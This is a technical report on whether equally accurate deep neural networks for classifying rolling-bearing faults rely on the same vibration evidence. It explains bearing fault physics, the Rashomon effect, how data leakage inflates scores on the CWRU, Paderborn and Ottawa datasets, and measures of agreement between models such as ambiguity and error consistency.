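# Whether equally accurate deep fault classifiers rely on the same evidence, and how to test it

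## Bearing faults, the networks that classify them and why several solutions can fit

Rolling-element bearings support the shafts of motors, pumps and fans, and they wear out. A bearing consists of an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that stays still in its housing, a row of balls or rollers between the rings, and a cage that spaces them evenly. *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems* cites statistics that attribute 40 to 70% of failures in electric motors and drives to bearing damage. Maintenance engineers therefore fix a vibration sensor to the housing and look for signs of damage in the recording. A fault classifier is a model that automates this step by assigning a machine signal to a health state, such as healthy, inner-ring fault or outer-ring fault.

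Deep neural networks now classify bearing faults very well, and networks with quite different designs often reach nearly the same test accuracy. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, trained five networks on the same vibration data, found that many of them scored alike, and asked whether they also shared internal reasoning. Equal scores cannot answer this question, because a damaged bearing's vibration carries several clues to the same fault, and two networks can both be right while using different ones.

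### The vibration of a damaged bearing

Suppose the outer ring has a small pit. Each ball that rolls over the pit strikes it, and the strike sets the metal between the bearing and the sensor ringing at its own natural frequencies. The ringing dies away, the next ball arrives, and the cycle repeats. Decker and colleagues model the strikes as a train of impulses:

i(t) = Σₖ a(t) δ(t − kT)

Here δ is a unit impulse, T is the time between strikes, and a(t) is the strength of each strike, which depends on the size of the fault and on how the load spreads over the bearing. A single strike produces a decaying oscillation, the impulse response:

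h(t) = e^(−t/τ) cos(2π f_res t)

The resonance frequency f_res sets the pitch of the ringing and τ sets how fast it fades. The fault vibration at the sensor is then

x(t) = h(t) * i(t)

where the asterisk stands for convolution. In practice that means placing a copy of h at every strike, scaling it by the strength of that strike, and adding up the copies. Real recordings also contain noise and the vibration of everything else in the machine.

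In the model, strikes come at a rate of 1/T, typically around a hundred per second, while the structure rings in a resonance band in the thousands of hertz. Only the strike rate depends on where the fault is. The resonance depends on the machine, so *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI* (2022) sets it to an arbitrary value in its synthetic fault signals.

Geometry fixes the strike rate. The outer ring stands still and the inner ring turns at the shaft frequency f, so the balls and their cage circle at slightly under half of f:

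f_cage = (f/2) (1 − (d/D) cos α)

In this formula d is the ball diameter, D is the pitch diameter (the circle through the ball centres), and α is the angle at which the balls touch the rings. If the bearing has n balls, they pass a pit on the outer ring n × f_cage times a second. A pit on the inner ring moves with the shaft, so the balls pass it n × (f − f_cage) times a second. These are the two fault frequencies, the ball-pass frequency of the outer ring (BPFO) and of the inner ring (BPFI):

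BPFO = (n/2) f (1 − (d/D) cos α)

BPFI = (n/2) f (1 + (d/D) cos α)

When the BPFO and BPFI are added, the terms in d/D cancel and leave n × f, so any published pair of values can be checked quickly. *Fault diagnosis of rolling element bearings with a spectrum searching method* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2015) lists them as 3.585 and 5.415 times the shaft frequency for the test bearing at Case Western Reserve University, the source of the field's best-known recordings. At 30 rotations a second, the BPFO is 107.55 Hz and the BPFI is 162.45 Hz. They sum to 270 Hz, or 9 × 30, because the bearing has nine balls. At that speed, strikes are about 9.3 milliseconds apart for an outer-ring fault and 6.2 milliseconds apart for an inner-ring fault.

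Real strikes are not evenly spaced, because balls slip as well as roll. Li and colleagues simulated this for a fault with 110 strikes a second by shifting each strike at random by up to 8 samples, when the average gap was 109 samples. Each strike caused ringing at 3,900 Hz that faded to about a third of its initial strength in 1.1 milliseconds, a little over four oscillations. Slip smears the higher multiples of the fault frequency across the spectrum, and other vibration usually masks the lower ones. Engineers therefore use envelope analysis. They filter the recording to the resonance band, trace the outline of the bursts, and compute the spectrum of that outline, which has a peak at the strike rate.

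Inner-ring faults leave a second mark. The pit travels with the shaft in and out of the loaded part of the bearing, so a(t) rises and falls once per turn. The envelope spectra that Lessmeier and colleagues published for a shaft turning at 25 Hz show both patterns. Outer-ring damage gives a peak at 76.25 Hz and at multiples of it. Inner-ring damage gives a peak at 123.3 Hz with side peaks at steps of 25 Hz around it. (Their bearings have eight balls, and the two values add up to just under the 200 Hz that the formulas require.)

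A classifier can therefore tell the two faults apart by the strike rate or the once-per-turn swelling. In a small dataset, it may also be able to use the ringing itself. The resonance is not inherently tied to either ring, but if a laboratory recorded its inner-ring faults on only a few bearings, those recordings may well share a tonal feature unrelated to the position of the damage.

### Two public datasets

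The Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) recordings come from a two-horsepower motor. Researchers cut single pits into its bearings by electro-discharge machining, which erodes metal with sparks. According to the university's *Bearing Data Center*, the pits are 0.007 to 0.040 inches across and sit on the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball, and the motor's speed fell from 1797 rpm with no load to 1720 rpm at 3 horsepower. Those speeds are 29.95 and 28.67 rotations a second, so the values worked out above for 30 Hz apply to the unloaded motor. The university's *Apparatus & Procedures* gives sampling rates of 12,000 and 48,000 per second. Vashishtha, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing machine fault diagnosis*, point out that the dataset was not designed for machine learning and that careless use of it produces scores with little meaning.

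Lessmeier and colleagues at Paderborn University built the other dataset mainly to study motor currents, and recorded vibration as a reference, both at 64,000 samples per second. It covers 32 ball bearings. Six are healthy, 12 have artificial damage from spark erosion, drilling or an electric engraver, and 14 have real damage from accelerated lifetime tests, in which the bearings ran under heavy load with poor lubrication. Each bearing ran at four settings of speed, torque and radial force. Of the 14 bearings with real damage, three have damage on both rings, and three have damage spread over a length of raceway. Spread-out damage tends to produce broadband vibration, which the impulse-train model describes poorly.

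### Four ways to process a one-dimensional signal

All five networks come from image recognition, and Decker and colleagues adapted them to take a row of raw signal values. LeNet and AlexNet are plain convolutional networks; the others are a residual network (ResNet), a densely connected network (DenseNet) and a vision transformer. Each input is a short segment of the signal, which for CWRU is 3,000 or 9,000 samples long. At 48,000 samples per second, the shorter segment lasts 62.5 milliseconds, enough for six or seven outer-ring strikes or about ten inner-ring strikes.

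A plain convolutional network slides a set of short filters along the signal. At each position, a filter multiplies the samples by its weights and adds up the products, and a nonlinear function sets small or negative sums to zero or squashes them. The result is large where the signal resembles the filter. Pooling keeps one value from each small group of neighbours, and the next layer applies new filters to what remains. Each further layer therefore responds to a longer stretch of signal, called its receptive field. The original LeNet for images has two rounds of filters five wide, each followed by pooling in twos. In a one-dimensional version, a value at the end of the convolutional part depends on only 16 samples, or a third of a millisecond at the CWRU rate. That is long enough to capture the shape of the ringing but far too short to span the 446 samples between two outer-ring strikes.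 The fully connected layers that follow can detect a rhythm only from the positions of the bursts, and they have to do so for every possible offset because a segment can begin at any point in the cycle. This design seems to make the shape of the ringing easier to learn than the strike rate.

In a residual network, a block of layers computes a correction F(x) and adds it to the block's input x. If the correction is close to zero, the signal passes through almost unchanged. This shortcut makes very deep networks trainable, and depth widens the receptive field until it can cover more than one strike. Standard residual networks also average each feature over all positions before the final classification, which discards where bursts occurred but keeps how much bursting there was. Because inner-ring strikes are 1.5 times as frequent as outer-ring strikes, a network could separate the two faults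 by the amount of bursting in the segment, without measuring the time between strikes. Such a network would barely distinguish periodic strikes from the same number of strikes at random times.

A dense network concatenates features instead of adding them. Within a block, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. Later layers can therefore use features that span a fraction of a millisecond, in their original form, alongside features that span several strikes. This design may combine ringing and rhythm more readily than a plain network does.

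The transformer first cuts the segment into patches, here of 250 samples each, turns each patch into a vector, and adds a code for its position. Self-attention then updates each patch's vector with a weighted average over all the patches, where the weights depend on how well pairs of vectors match. A 3,000-sample segment gives 12 patches, and any two can affect each other in the first layer, however far apart they are. But a patch is shorter than the gap between strikes for either ring (446 samples for the outer and about 295 for the inner), so it captures the ringing and strength of at most one burst, and the transformer can obtain the strike rate only by comparing patches.

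Each design makes some computations easier than others, but a large enough network of any of the four kinds could in principle compute the strike rate. The training data, the length of training and chance also affect what a network computes. Tests on the trained models are therefore needed to show whether the differences suggested by their designs exist.

### Why many solutions fit the same data

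The statistician Leo Breiman gave this situation a name in 2001: the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. In machine learning it means that several models fit the same data about equally well and yet imply different explanations of it. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, use a formal version that they credit to Fisher and colleagues (2019). Take a class of models F, a loss L measured on held-out data, and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within ε of the best:

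R_ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }, where L* is the lowest loss of any model in F

If the loss is the error rate, a model meets the condition when its accuracy is at most ε below the best. Suppose four fault classifiers score 99.6, 99.4, 99.2 and 97.0%. With ε at half a percentage point, only the first three belong to the set. For the question in this report, F has to include networks from all four families, which the definition permits.

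Nobody can list the whole Rashomon set of a neural network, because its weights vary continuously. Apicella and colleagues approximate it by training 100 copies of one network with different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run) and keeping those within the tolerance. On a benchmark of clothing images, their 100 copies averaged about 93% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so almost the entire pool qualified even at small tolerances. CWRU is probably an even more crowded case. Saouli, Touba and Boudiaf (2025), in *Hybrid Diagnostic Framework for Interpretable Bearing Fault Classification*, reached 100% on it, and once the best possible error is zero, every other perfect model belongs to the set at any tolerance. (Data leakage, meaning information shared between training and test data that real use would not supply, may inflate such scores.)

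Several solutions can fit the same data because the training loss depends only on a model's outputs for the training examples. If the strike rate and the once-per-turn swelling can each separate the classes in those examples on their own, then networks that use either one or a blend of both can have the same loss. Their outputs would differ on a machine that loads its bearing evenly all the way round, where the swelling disappears but the strike rate stays.

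More varied data can rule some solutions out. Across the whole CWRU speed range, the BPFO stays between about 103 and 107 Hz and the BPFI between about 155 and 162 Hz, so a fixed cut-off at 130 Hz separates outer-ring from inner-ring faults without any information about shaft speed. That shortcut fails on the Paderborn recordings, where an inner-ring fault at 900 rpm produces about 74 strikes a second and an outer-ring fault at 1500 rpm produces about 76. The quarter-second segments that Decker and colleagues cut from these recordings are too short for an ordinary spectrum to separate the two rates. A network has to relate the strike rate to the shaft speed or find some other clue. Enough variety of this kind might eventually leave the physical relationship as the only solution that works, but with 32 bearings on a single test rig, a network could just as well rely on peculiarities of individual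 bearings.

### What "the same reasoning" can mean

Two fault classifiers could be the same in three senses, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Equally accurate classifiers may agree on the class of every test recording. They may share decision features, meaning that changes to the same properties of the signal change their outputs. Or they may carry out the same internal computation, with corresponding intermediate steps in corresponding places. Apicella and colleagues similarly distinguish models that disagree on individual inputs from models that give the same answer based on different evidence. They report the term "procedural multiplicity", from Black and colleagues (2022), for models that perform equally well through different internal mechanisms.

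Two models can make identical predictions on a test set and still use different decision features, because the competing clues may always occur together in the test recordings. Two models that agreed on every conceivable signal, including artificial ones, would have the same decision features by definition, but they could still differ internally. For example, shuffling the order of the filters in one layer and rewiring the next layer to match changes that layer's activation vectors without changing any output. The kind of agreement that matters depends on the use. An engineer who wants to swap one model for another on the same machine may need only matching predictions, while one who plans to move the model to a different machine needs to know the decision features.

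The second and third senses are easy to confuse. An encoded feature is a property that can be read from a model's activations, whether or not the output depends on it. For example, a network's last hidden layer might have two independent directions, v and u. Activation along v tracks the strike rate, activation along u tracks the pitch of the ringing, and the score for "outer-ring fault" is a weighted sum that gives u a large weight and v a weight of zero. A linear classifier trained on the activations could recover the strike rate from v almost perfectly, and an engineer might conclude that the network had learned the textbook rule. But if the strikes in an outer-ring recording were respaced from 107.55 to 162.45 per second, with each burst of ringing unchanged, the activation along v would shift and the network would still report an outer-ring fault. The strike rate is therefore an encoded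 feature of this network, while its decision feature is the pitch of the ringing.

A linear classifier can sometimes read the strike rate from a network's activations even when the network doesn't use it, because early layers pass on much of their input, useful or not. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make the same point about language models, that a classifier trained on activations shows that information is decodable but not whether the model uses it. On the artificial Paderborn bearing faults, two of the networks Decker and colleagues trained encoded the fault-frequency pattern but appeared to classify by other patterns in the signal. A linear classifier may also miss the strike rate when the output does depend on it, if the network represents it in some curved or scattered form.

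## Checking what the matching accuracies measure

A high test score shows that a network detects faults only if it has no easier way to label the test recordings, and in most bearing studies it does have one. All recordings of one bearing share peculiarities unrelated to the type of damage, such as how tightly the bearing sits in its housing. In the CWRU data, each damaged bearing also has a single label. A network trained on recordings of a bearing can therefore recognise that bearing and output its label. If the test recordings come from the same bearings, the network will score close to 100% without having learned anything about inner-ring or outer-ring faults in general. A second network of quite different design can do the same and reach the same accuracy.

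These peculiarities are probably strong in the CWRU recordings. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) cites Smith and Randall, who observed that the assembly of the test rig affected their diagnoses more than the size of the fault did. Changing a bearing means taking the rig apart and rebuilding it, so each damaged bearing was recorded in a different assembly of the rig.

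### How one bearing gets into both training and test data

Researchers usually cut each recording into short segments before training, and leakage depends on how they split those segments between the training and test sets. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leakage within a recording from leakage between recordings of the same bearing.

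Segment-level leakage occurs when segments of one recording go into both the training and the test data, as they do when researchers shuffle all segments before splitting them. It can occur even when the segments don't overlap, because speed, load and background noise barely change during a ten-second recording. A segment from the eighth second therefore closely resembles one from the third.

A repetition-wise split keeps each recording whole but puts repeated recordings of one bearing, made at the same settings, in both the training and test sets. This is possible with the Paderborn data, which contain 20 recordings of every bearing at each of the four settings. A condition-wise split divides the recordings by speed or load. For example, a network might train on a bearing at 0, 1 and 2 horsepower and be tested on the same bearing at 3. Every test bearing still appears in the training data,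 though many researchers choose this split because it looks like a demanding test.

A bearing-wise split rules out all of these. It puts all recordings from each physical bearing in either the training set or the test set, so the network has not been trained on any of the test bearings.

Having the same bearing in the training and test sets inflates the score only when the bearing's identity reveals the label. The University of Ottawa recorded each of 20 bearings three times: healthy, with a weak fault and with a strong one. A network that recognised one of these bearings could not infer from its identity alone whether it was damaged.

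Most studies use leaky splits. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025, ten of them drawn at random from one leading journal. Eight papers used a random split, nine a condition-wise split, and one gave no details. Sixteen of the 18 reported scores above 98%, including five of 100%. The sample is small, but larger reviews they cite show the same pattern. One found that 40 of 41 CWRU studies had designs open to leakage, and another found rigorous splits in only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024.

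### A toy example with a known ceiling

Vieira and colleagues built a synthetic dataset that isolates the mechanism. It has 48 imaginary bearings, 24 healthy and 24 faulty, with 40 samples from each. Each sample is a list of 51 numbers that stand for features a network might extract from a vibration signal. Three are fault features, with a mean of 1.5 on faulty bearings and 0 on healthy ones. The other 48 are identity features, one for each bearing. In a bearing's samples, its own identity feature has a mean of 8 and the other 47 have a mean of 0. Every number also contains Gaussian noise with a variance of 1.

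On a new bearing, only the three fault features carry useful information. Noise makes the healthy and faulty values overlap, so even a perfect classifier makes mistakes, and the best possible accuracy follows from a short calculation. Let X₁ to X_N be the fault features, with N = 3, and let A = 1.5 be their mean on a faulty bearing. Since half the bearings are faulty, the best rule is to pick whichever state makes the observed values more likely. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

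log [ p(X | faulty) / p(X | healthy) ] = Σᵢ [ Xᵢ² − (Xᵢ − A)² ] / 2 = A Σᵢ Xᵢ − N A² / 2

This is positive exactly when the average of the features exceeds A/2. The best rule therefore averages the three features and reports a fault if the result is above 0.75. Averaging N independent values shrinks the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1/√N, which is 0.577 here. The threshold lies 0.75 from the mean of each class, or 1.299 standard deviations, so the rule is right with probability

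Φ(A√N / 2) = Φ(1.299) ≈ 0.9030

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. No classifier can be expected to beat 90.30% on new bearings.

An identity feature can easily beat it on familiar bearings. The feature separates its own bearing from the others by 8 standard deviations, so a threshold at 4 is wrong about three times in 100,000.

Vieira and colleagues trained two classifiers on these data. Logistic regression multiplies each of the 51 features by a weight, adds the results, and reports a fault if the sum is high enough. It can give positive weights to the identity features of faulty training bearings and negative weights to those of healthy ones. With ten training bearings and weights of equal size, the identity features alone would correctly classify about 99% of new samples from those bearings. On a bearing that wasn't in the training set, the same weights add only noise, which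 partly obscures the fault features.

A decision tree makes a series of cuts, each on a single feature, and this tree could make at most three in a row. A cut on an identity feature separates one bearing and leaves the others mixed, so with 20 training bearings, half of them faulty, it classifies only 55% of the samples correctly. A cut on one fault feature classifies 77% correctly. Three cuts in a row are too few to memorise 20 bearings one at a time, so the tree is more accurate when it uses the fault features, which also work on new bearings.

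Logistic regression scored higher than the tree on test samples from the training bearings, even exceeding the 90.30% ceiling, but the tree did better on new bearings once the training set had four or more bearings. An engineer who relied on the first, leaky test would have chosen the worse fault detector. Adding training bearings improved both classifiers on new bearings and reduced how much leakage inflated the scores.

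The example proves only that such a reversal can happen, because its designers chose how strong the identity features would be. The best achievable score is also known in this example, so a score of 97% would reveal the leak, but nobody knows that limit for real recordings.

### Changing only the test data

On real recordings, accuracy falls sharply when researchers train and test on different damaged bearings. In *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022) did this by dividing the recordings by fault size instead of load, since each size of each fault is on a different bearing. Rosa and colleagues report that the convolutional networks' accuracy fell from 95% to 53% on a task with seven classes.

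*A Closer Look at Bearing Fault Classification Approaches* (Abburi, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) trained simpler classifiers on faults at the motor's drive end and tested them on faults at its fan end. Accuracy fell from 85.1% on a random split to 70.0% on this one for a support vector machine, and from 85.8% to 69.5% for a naive Bayes classifier.

Neither study removed leakage completely. CWRU has only one pair of healthy bearings, and both studies put recordings of that pair in both the training and test data. This may help explain why naive Bayes scored 100% in Abburi and colleagues' test of telling faulty bearings from healthy ones.

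Accuracy may also drop because moving some bearings to the test set leaves fewer for training, so the network learns from less variety. Abburi and colleagues also caution that their two test sets are not comparable. To keep the training data the same, Vieira and colleagues trained each network once and scored it on several test sets, so any difference in score comes from the test data.

They measured performance by macro AUROC. Their network outputs a separate score for each fault type, which rises with the evidence for that fault. An engineer has to set a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of faults caught against the share of examples without the fault that trigger an alarm, at every threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals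 the probability that a random example with the fault scores higher than a random example without it, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Macro AUROC is the average over the fault types. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on how common each fault is. If 90% of the examples are faulty, a model that always reports a fault has an accuracy of 90% but an AUROC of 50%.

These experiments used WDCNN, a convolutional network with unusually wide filters in its first layer. Vieira and colleagues trained separate copies on the raw signal (time), its spectrum (frequency) and its envelope spectrum. The table gives the average macro AUROC in percent.

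| Dataset | Test data | Time | Frequency | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paderborn | New bearings | 54.25 | 61.25 | 76.98 |
| Paderborn | Same bearings, new setting | 86.88 | 92.27 | 87.79 |
| Paderborn | Same bearings and setting, new repetition | 98.57 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| Paderborn | Later part of the training recordings | 98.56 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| CWRU | New bearings | 63.17 | 64.34 | 63.89 |
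| CWRU | Same bearings, new load | 100.00 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| CWRU | Later part of the training recordings | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Ottawa | New bearings | 87.25 | 90.21 | 87.34 |
| Ottawa | Some strong-fault recordings from training bearings | 90.23 | 94.15 | 93.79 |
| Ottawa | Later part of the training recordings | 99.88 | 100.00 | 99.88 |

For Paderborn, they used 17 bearings: six healthy, six with real inner-ring damage and five with real outer-ring damage. In each of 20 splits, the networks trained on three of the four settings, 15 of the 20 repetitions and the first 75% of each recording. The held-out settings, repetitions and recording ends supplied the leaky tests. With raw signals, the networks did barely better than chance on new bearings but reached 98.57% on new repetitions from bearings they had trained on. Both results come from the same trained networks, so a smaller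 training set cannot explain the gap. The networks also did no worse on new repetitions than on the unused ends of the training recordings, so keeping each recording entirely in the training set or the test set gave no protection against leakage.

The CWRU experiment trained on only three recordings at a time, one each of an inner-ring, outer-ring and ball fault, all at the same load and fault size. Scores were near-perfect on the same three bearings at the other loads but fell to about 64% on new bearings. The new bearings also had different fault sizes, which may account for part of the fall, although Smith and Randall's observation about assembly suggests that size was not the main reason.

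Vieira and colleagues also examined one CWRU network trained on raw signals, taking the 15 features with the largest final-layer weights for each fault type. These features gave nearly the same pattern for one bearing at all four loads, but the pattern was inconsistent on other bearings with inner-ring or outer-ring faults. The features for ball faults carried over better to other bearings, but other faults also activated them. The network's score with data leakage was perfect for all three fault types, but on new bearings its AUROC was 94.8% for inner-ring faults, 78.7% for ball faults and 53.9% for outer-ring faults. It had therefore learned something useful about inner-ring faults but almost nothing general about outer-ring faults.

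Leakage between recordings of the same bearing raised scores by only 3 to 6.4 points on the Ottawa data. One likely reason is that the networks also trained on healthy recordings of those bearings, so recognizing a bearing was not enough to determine its label. Another is that only part of the test set came from bearings in the training data. Leakage within recordings still raised the scores to almost 100%.

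A model can score poorly even on bearings it saw in training. In *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik trained eight models on three Paderborn settings and tested them on the fourth, which has a lower shaft speed. No model exceeded 0.553 on macro-F1, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms, averages over the classes and has a maximum of 1. A large change in speed can apparently make a bearing from the training data hard to classify.

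### Differences between models that leakage hides

On new Paderborn bearings, the envelope spectrum scored almost 23 points higher than the raw signal, which makes physical sense because the envelope spectrum shows the strike rate directly. On new repetitions of familiar bearings, all three inputs scored within 1.5 points of each other. On a new setting, the ordinary spectrum scored highest, and the envelope spectrum was less than a point ahead of the raw signal. Leakage thus made very different fault detectors look about equally accurate in the repetition test and produced the wrong ranking in the setting test.

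Scores also differ between architectures. Vieira and colleagues tuned five convolutional networks on the Ottawa data and scored them on five bearing-wise splits. The table gives each network's macro AUROC in percent, with the standard deviation across splits.

| Network | Time | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| WDCNN | 91.47 ± 4.87 | 93.24 ± 5.93 |
| WDTCNN (another wide-filter network) | 91.09 ± 5.99 | 87.32 ± 5.12 |
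| 1D-ConvNet (plain convolutional) | 85.99 ± 7.80 | 81.25 ± 6.23 |
| CDCN (densely connected) | 82.45 ± 10.54 | 89.36 ± 10.12 |
| RESNET1D (residual) | 76.05 ± 4.06 | 87.60 ± 10.13 |

The best and worst networks are 15 points apart on raw signals and 12 points apart on spectra. The residual network comes last on raw signals and third on spectra. With only five splits and such large standard deviations, the ranking of networks with similar scores means little. The scores are also the best found during tuning. Vieira and colleagues did not run all five networks on leaky test data, but the networks seem likely to have tied there, given how easily one of them reached 100%.

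Rosa and colleagues found similar gaps on CWRU. They used each damaged bearing for either training or testing, never both, and used the healthy pair only for testing. An 18-layer residual network reached a macro AUROC of 91.1%, a vision transformer 84.4% and a nine-layer convolutional network 72.8%. Only the two larger networks were pretrained on ordinary photographs, so the three differ in training as well as design.

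Knap and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether leakage hides such differences, because they ran the same eight types of model on both kinds of split. When only the load changed on CWRU, seven types scored between 0.97 and 1.00, and a plain fully connected network scored 0.781. When the test used a fault size absent from training, and therefore new bearings, the same fully connected design scored highest, at 0.515. A convolutional network fell from 1.000 to 0.245, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell from 0.993 to 0.186. The fully connected network averaged 0.512 over three seeds, so its lead did not depend on a single training run.

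This resembles the reversal in the toy example, but the order of the models that scored below chance is not worth interpreting. The second task had three classes, so random guessing would score about a third, and most of the models had learned nothing that carried over. On four Paderborn bearings kept out of training, all eight models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on four classes, not far above chance.

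Leakage may also have made deep networks look better than simpler methods, which have less capacity to memorise. Vieira and colleagues compared WDCNN with a random forest that used simple statistics of the signal and the strength of its envelope spectrum at the fault frequencies. On bearing-wise splits of CWRU, the forest scored 85.06% and the best version of WDCNN 74.51%. The forest also scored higher on recordings from Hanoi University of Science and Technology (HUST), with 80.50% against 76.86%. WDCNN scored higher on the Ottawa data, with 93.12% against 85.58%, and on Paderborn, with 79.56% against 69.76%. Deep networks therefore have an advantage on some datasets, but near-perfect scores on leaky splits don't show it.

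If two networks tie near 100% on bearings they saw in training, both may detect faults, both may recognise bearings, or one may do each. If both recognise bearings, comparing their decision features will show how they tell bearings apart, and even close agreement would not be evidence about fault detection. How Decker and colleagues split their data therefore matters for interpreting their five networks.

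### What a bearing-wise split leaves open

A network can pass a bearing-wise test without detecting faults. Vieira and colleagues give the example of a laboratory whose fault recordings all contain electrical or mechanical interference that its healthy recordings lack. The recordings of every new faulty bearing would contain the same interference, so a network could score well by detecting it.

*When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) lists several weaknesses of this kind that remain in real datasets after splitting them by bearing. In the Ottawa data, the bearing's manufacturer and the load both correlate with the fault, so two networks could reach the same accuracy because both had learned to recognise manufacturers. In the HUST data, each change of bearing also changes the geometry, so a bearing-wise split cannot separate the effects of the two.

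Another problem with CWRU is that it has only two healthy bearings, one at each end of the motor, so Vieira and colleagues had to train on one and test on the other. The change of bearing is then also a change of position. A sensor at one end can also pick up vibration from the bearing at the other. All CWRU recordings come from one rig, so no split of them can show how a network would perform on another machine.

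When a dataset has few bearings, setting some aside for testing can also weaken the classifier, because fewer remain for training. Vieira and colleagues varied the number of training bearings while holding the total number of training samples roughly constant, and scores rose with the number of bearings on all four datasets. Longer recordings of the same bearings don't make up for having fewer bearings. When Rosa and colleagues removed half the damaged bearings from the training data, macro AUROC fell from 91.1% to 79.8%, but when they kept all the bearings and used half of each recording, it fell only to 90.4%.

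Small test sets also make accuracies hard to compare. Each Paderborn split had two test bearings per class, and the standard deviation of WDCNN's score across splits was 13 to 20 points, depending on the input. If two networks differ by five points on one split, a different choice of bearings could easily reverse the result. Scoring both networks on the same 100 splits makes the comparison fairer, but all 100 reuse the same 17 bearings. A tie on such data may only mean that the test is too weak to detect a difference. The scores are also modest for practical use. With thresholds set to catch 90% of faults, the best Paderborn network raised false alarms for 24% of the examples without an inner-ring fault and 60% of those without an outer-ring fault.

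Some studies have found the Paderborn data easier to classify. Lessmeier and colleagues, who introduced the dataset, reported 98.3% accuracy with an apparently strict bearing-wise split, and two later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results. The discrepancy might come from a detail of the signal processing or a favourable choice of test bearings, and it is hard to tell which with so few bearings.

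## Comparing individual predictions and measuring the effect of retraining

Two networks with equal accuracy on new bearings can still misclassify different signals. Comparing their answers signal by signal is an easy first step because it needs no access to weights or layers. If the answers differ, the networks compute different functions, but matching answers reveal little about how each network reached them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of quicksort and mergesort, two algorithms that always return the same sorted list but use different steps.

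### Counting disagreements

The simplest measure of functional similarity, meaning how alike two models' outputs are, is the share of the N test signals on which models f and g give different labels:

d(f, g) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ)]

The bracket counts 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match.

Suppose two models each classify 1,000 signals as healthy or faulty with 95% accuracy, so each makes 50 errors. With only two classes, the models give the same wrong label to any signal they both misclassify, so they disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong. If they both misclassify the same s signals, they disagree on 100 − 2s signals, which is 0 if all their errors coincide and 100 if none do. With more classes, they can also disagree on a signal they both misclassify, for example when one labels an inner-ring fault as healthy and the other labels it as an outer-ring fault.

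Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, extend the count from two models to a whole set. They start from a baseline model f₀ and take the set S of all models whose error rate is at most ε above the baseline's. (If f₀ is the best model, S is the Rashomon set.) They then define two quantities:

discrepancy = max over f in S of d(f, f₀)

ambiguity = (1/N) Σᵢ max over f in S of 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

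Ambiguity is the share of signals that at least one model in the set classifies differently from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of classifications that could change if an engineer replaced the baseline with one other model from the set.

Accuracy limits discrepancy, because two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong. If the baseline has error rate e, discrepancy is at most 2e + ε, which gives the 100 signals in the example when e = 0.05 and ε = 0. Ambiguity can be much higher. If twenty models were each 95% accurate and their errors never overlapped, there would be a disagreement on every one of the 1,000 signals, though any two models would disagree on only 100. Adding models to a set can raise its ambiguity but never lower it, so a comparison between two pools is fair only if they are the same size.

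Large values do occur on real data. In a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most signals simply because both are usually right. Geirhos and colleagues correct for this with a measure called error consistency. They record each answer only as correct or incorrect. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make their errors independently, the expected share of signals that both get right or both get wrong is

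c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency compares the observed share, c_obs, with this value, using a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For two models with 95% accuracy, c_exp is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. If they are both right or both wrong on 960 of the 1,000 signals, κ is 0.055/0.095, or about 0.58. They then share 30 errors, while independent models would share two or three. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the accuracies are equal, the models behave as if one copied the other's result on a fraction κ of the signals, here 58%, and answered independently on the rest.

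When accuracy is high, κ can fall only slightly below zero. If the two models shared no errors, c_obs would be 0.90 and κ would be −0.05, which a reader could easily mistake for independence. Unequal accuracies also limit how high κ can go. If one model scores 95% and the other 99%, κ cannot exceed 0.32, even when the worse model makes every error the better one makes.

Networks of different design can make very consistent errors. Geirhos and colleagues tested image classifiers on 160 line drawings, and the highest κ between any two was 0.793, for a 121-layer DenseNet and an 18-layer ResNet. Such consistency is only limited evidence of shared decision features, because networks that use different features can still fail together on inputs that are hard for almost any method, such as a recording in which noise drowns out the strikes.

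### Perfect scores leave nothing to compare

When both models score 100%, disagreement, ambiguity and discrepancy are all zero, whatever features the models use. Error consistency is undefined, because c_obs and c_exp both equal 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. If only one model is perfect and the other has accuracy p, then c_obs and c_exp both equal p, so κ is 0 for every p below 1. This zero follows from the accuracies alone and is not evidence of different strategies. These measures are therefore uninformative for many published CWRU results.

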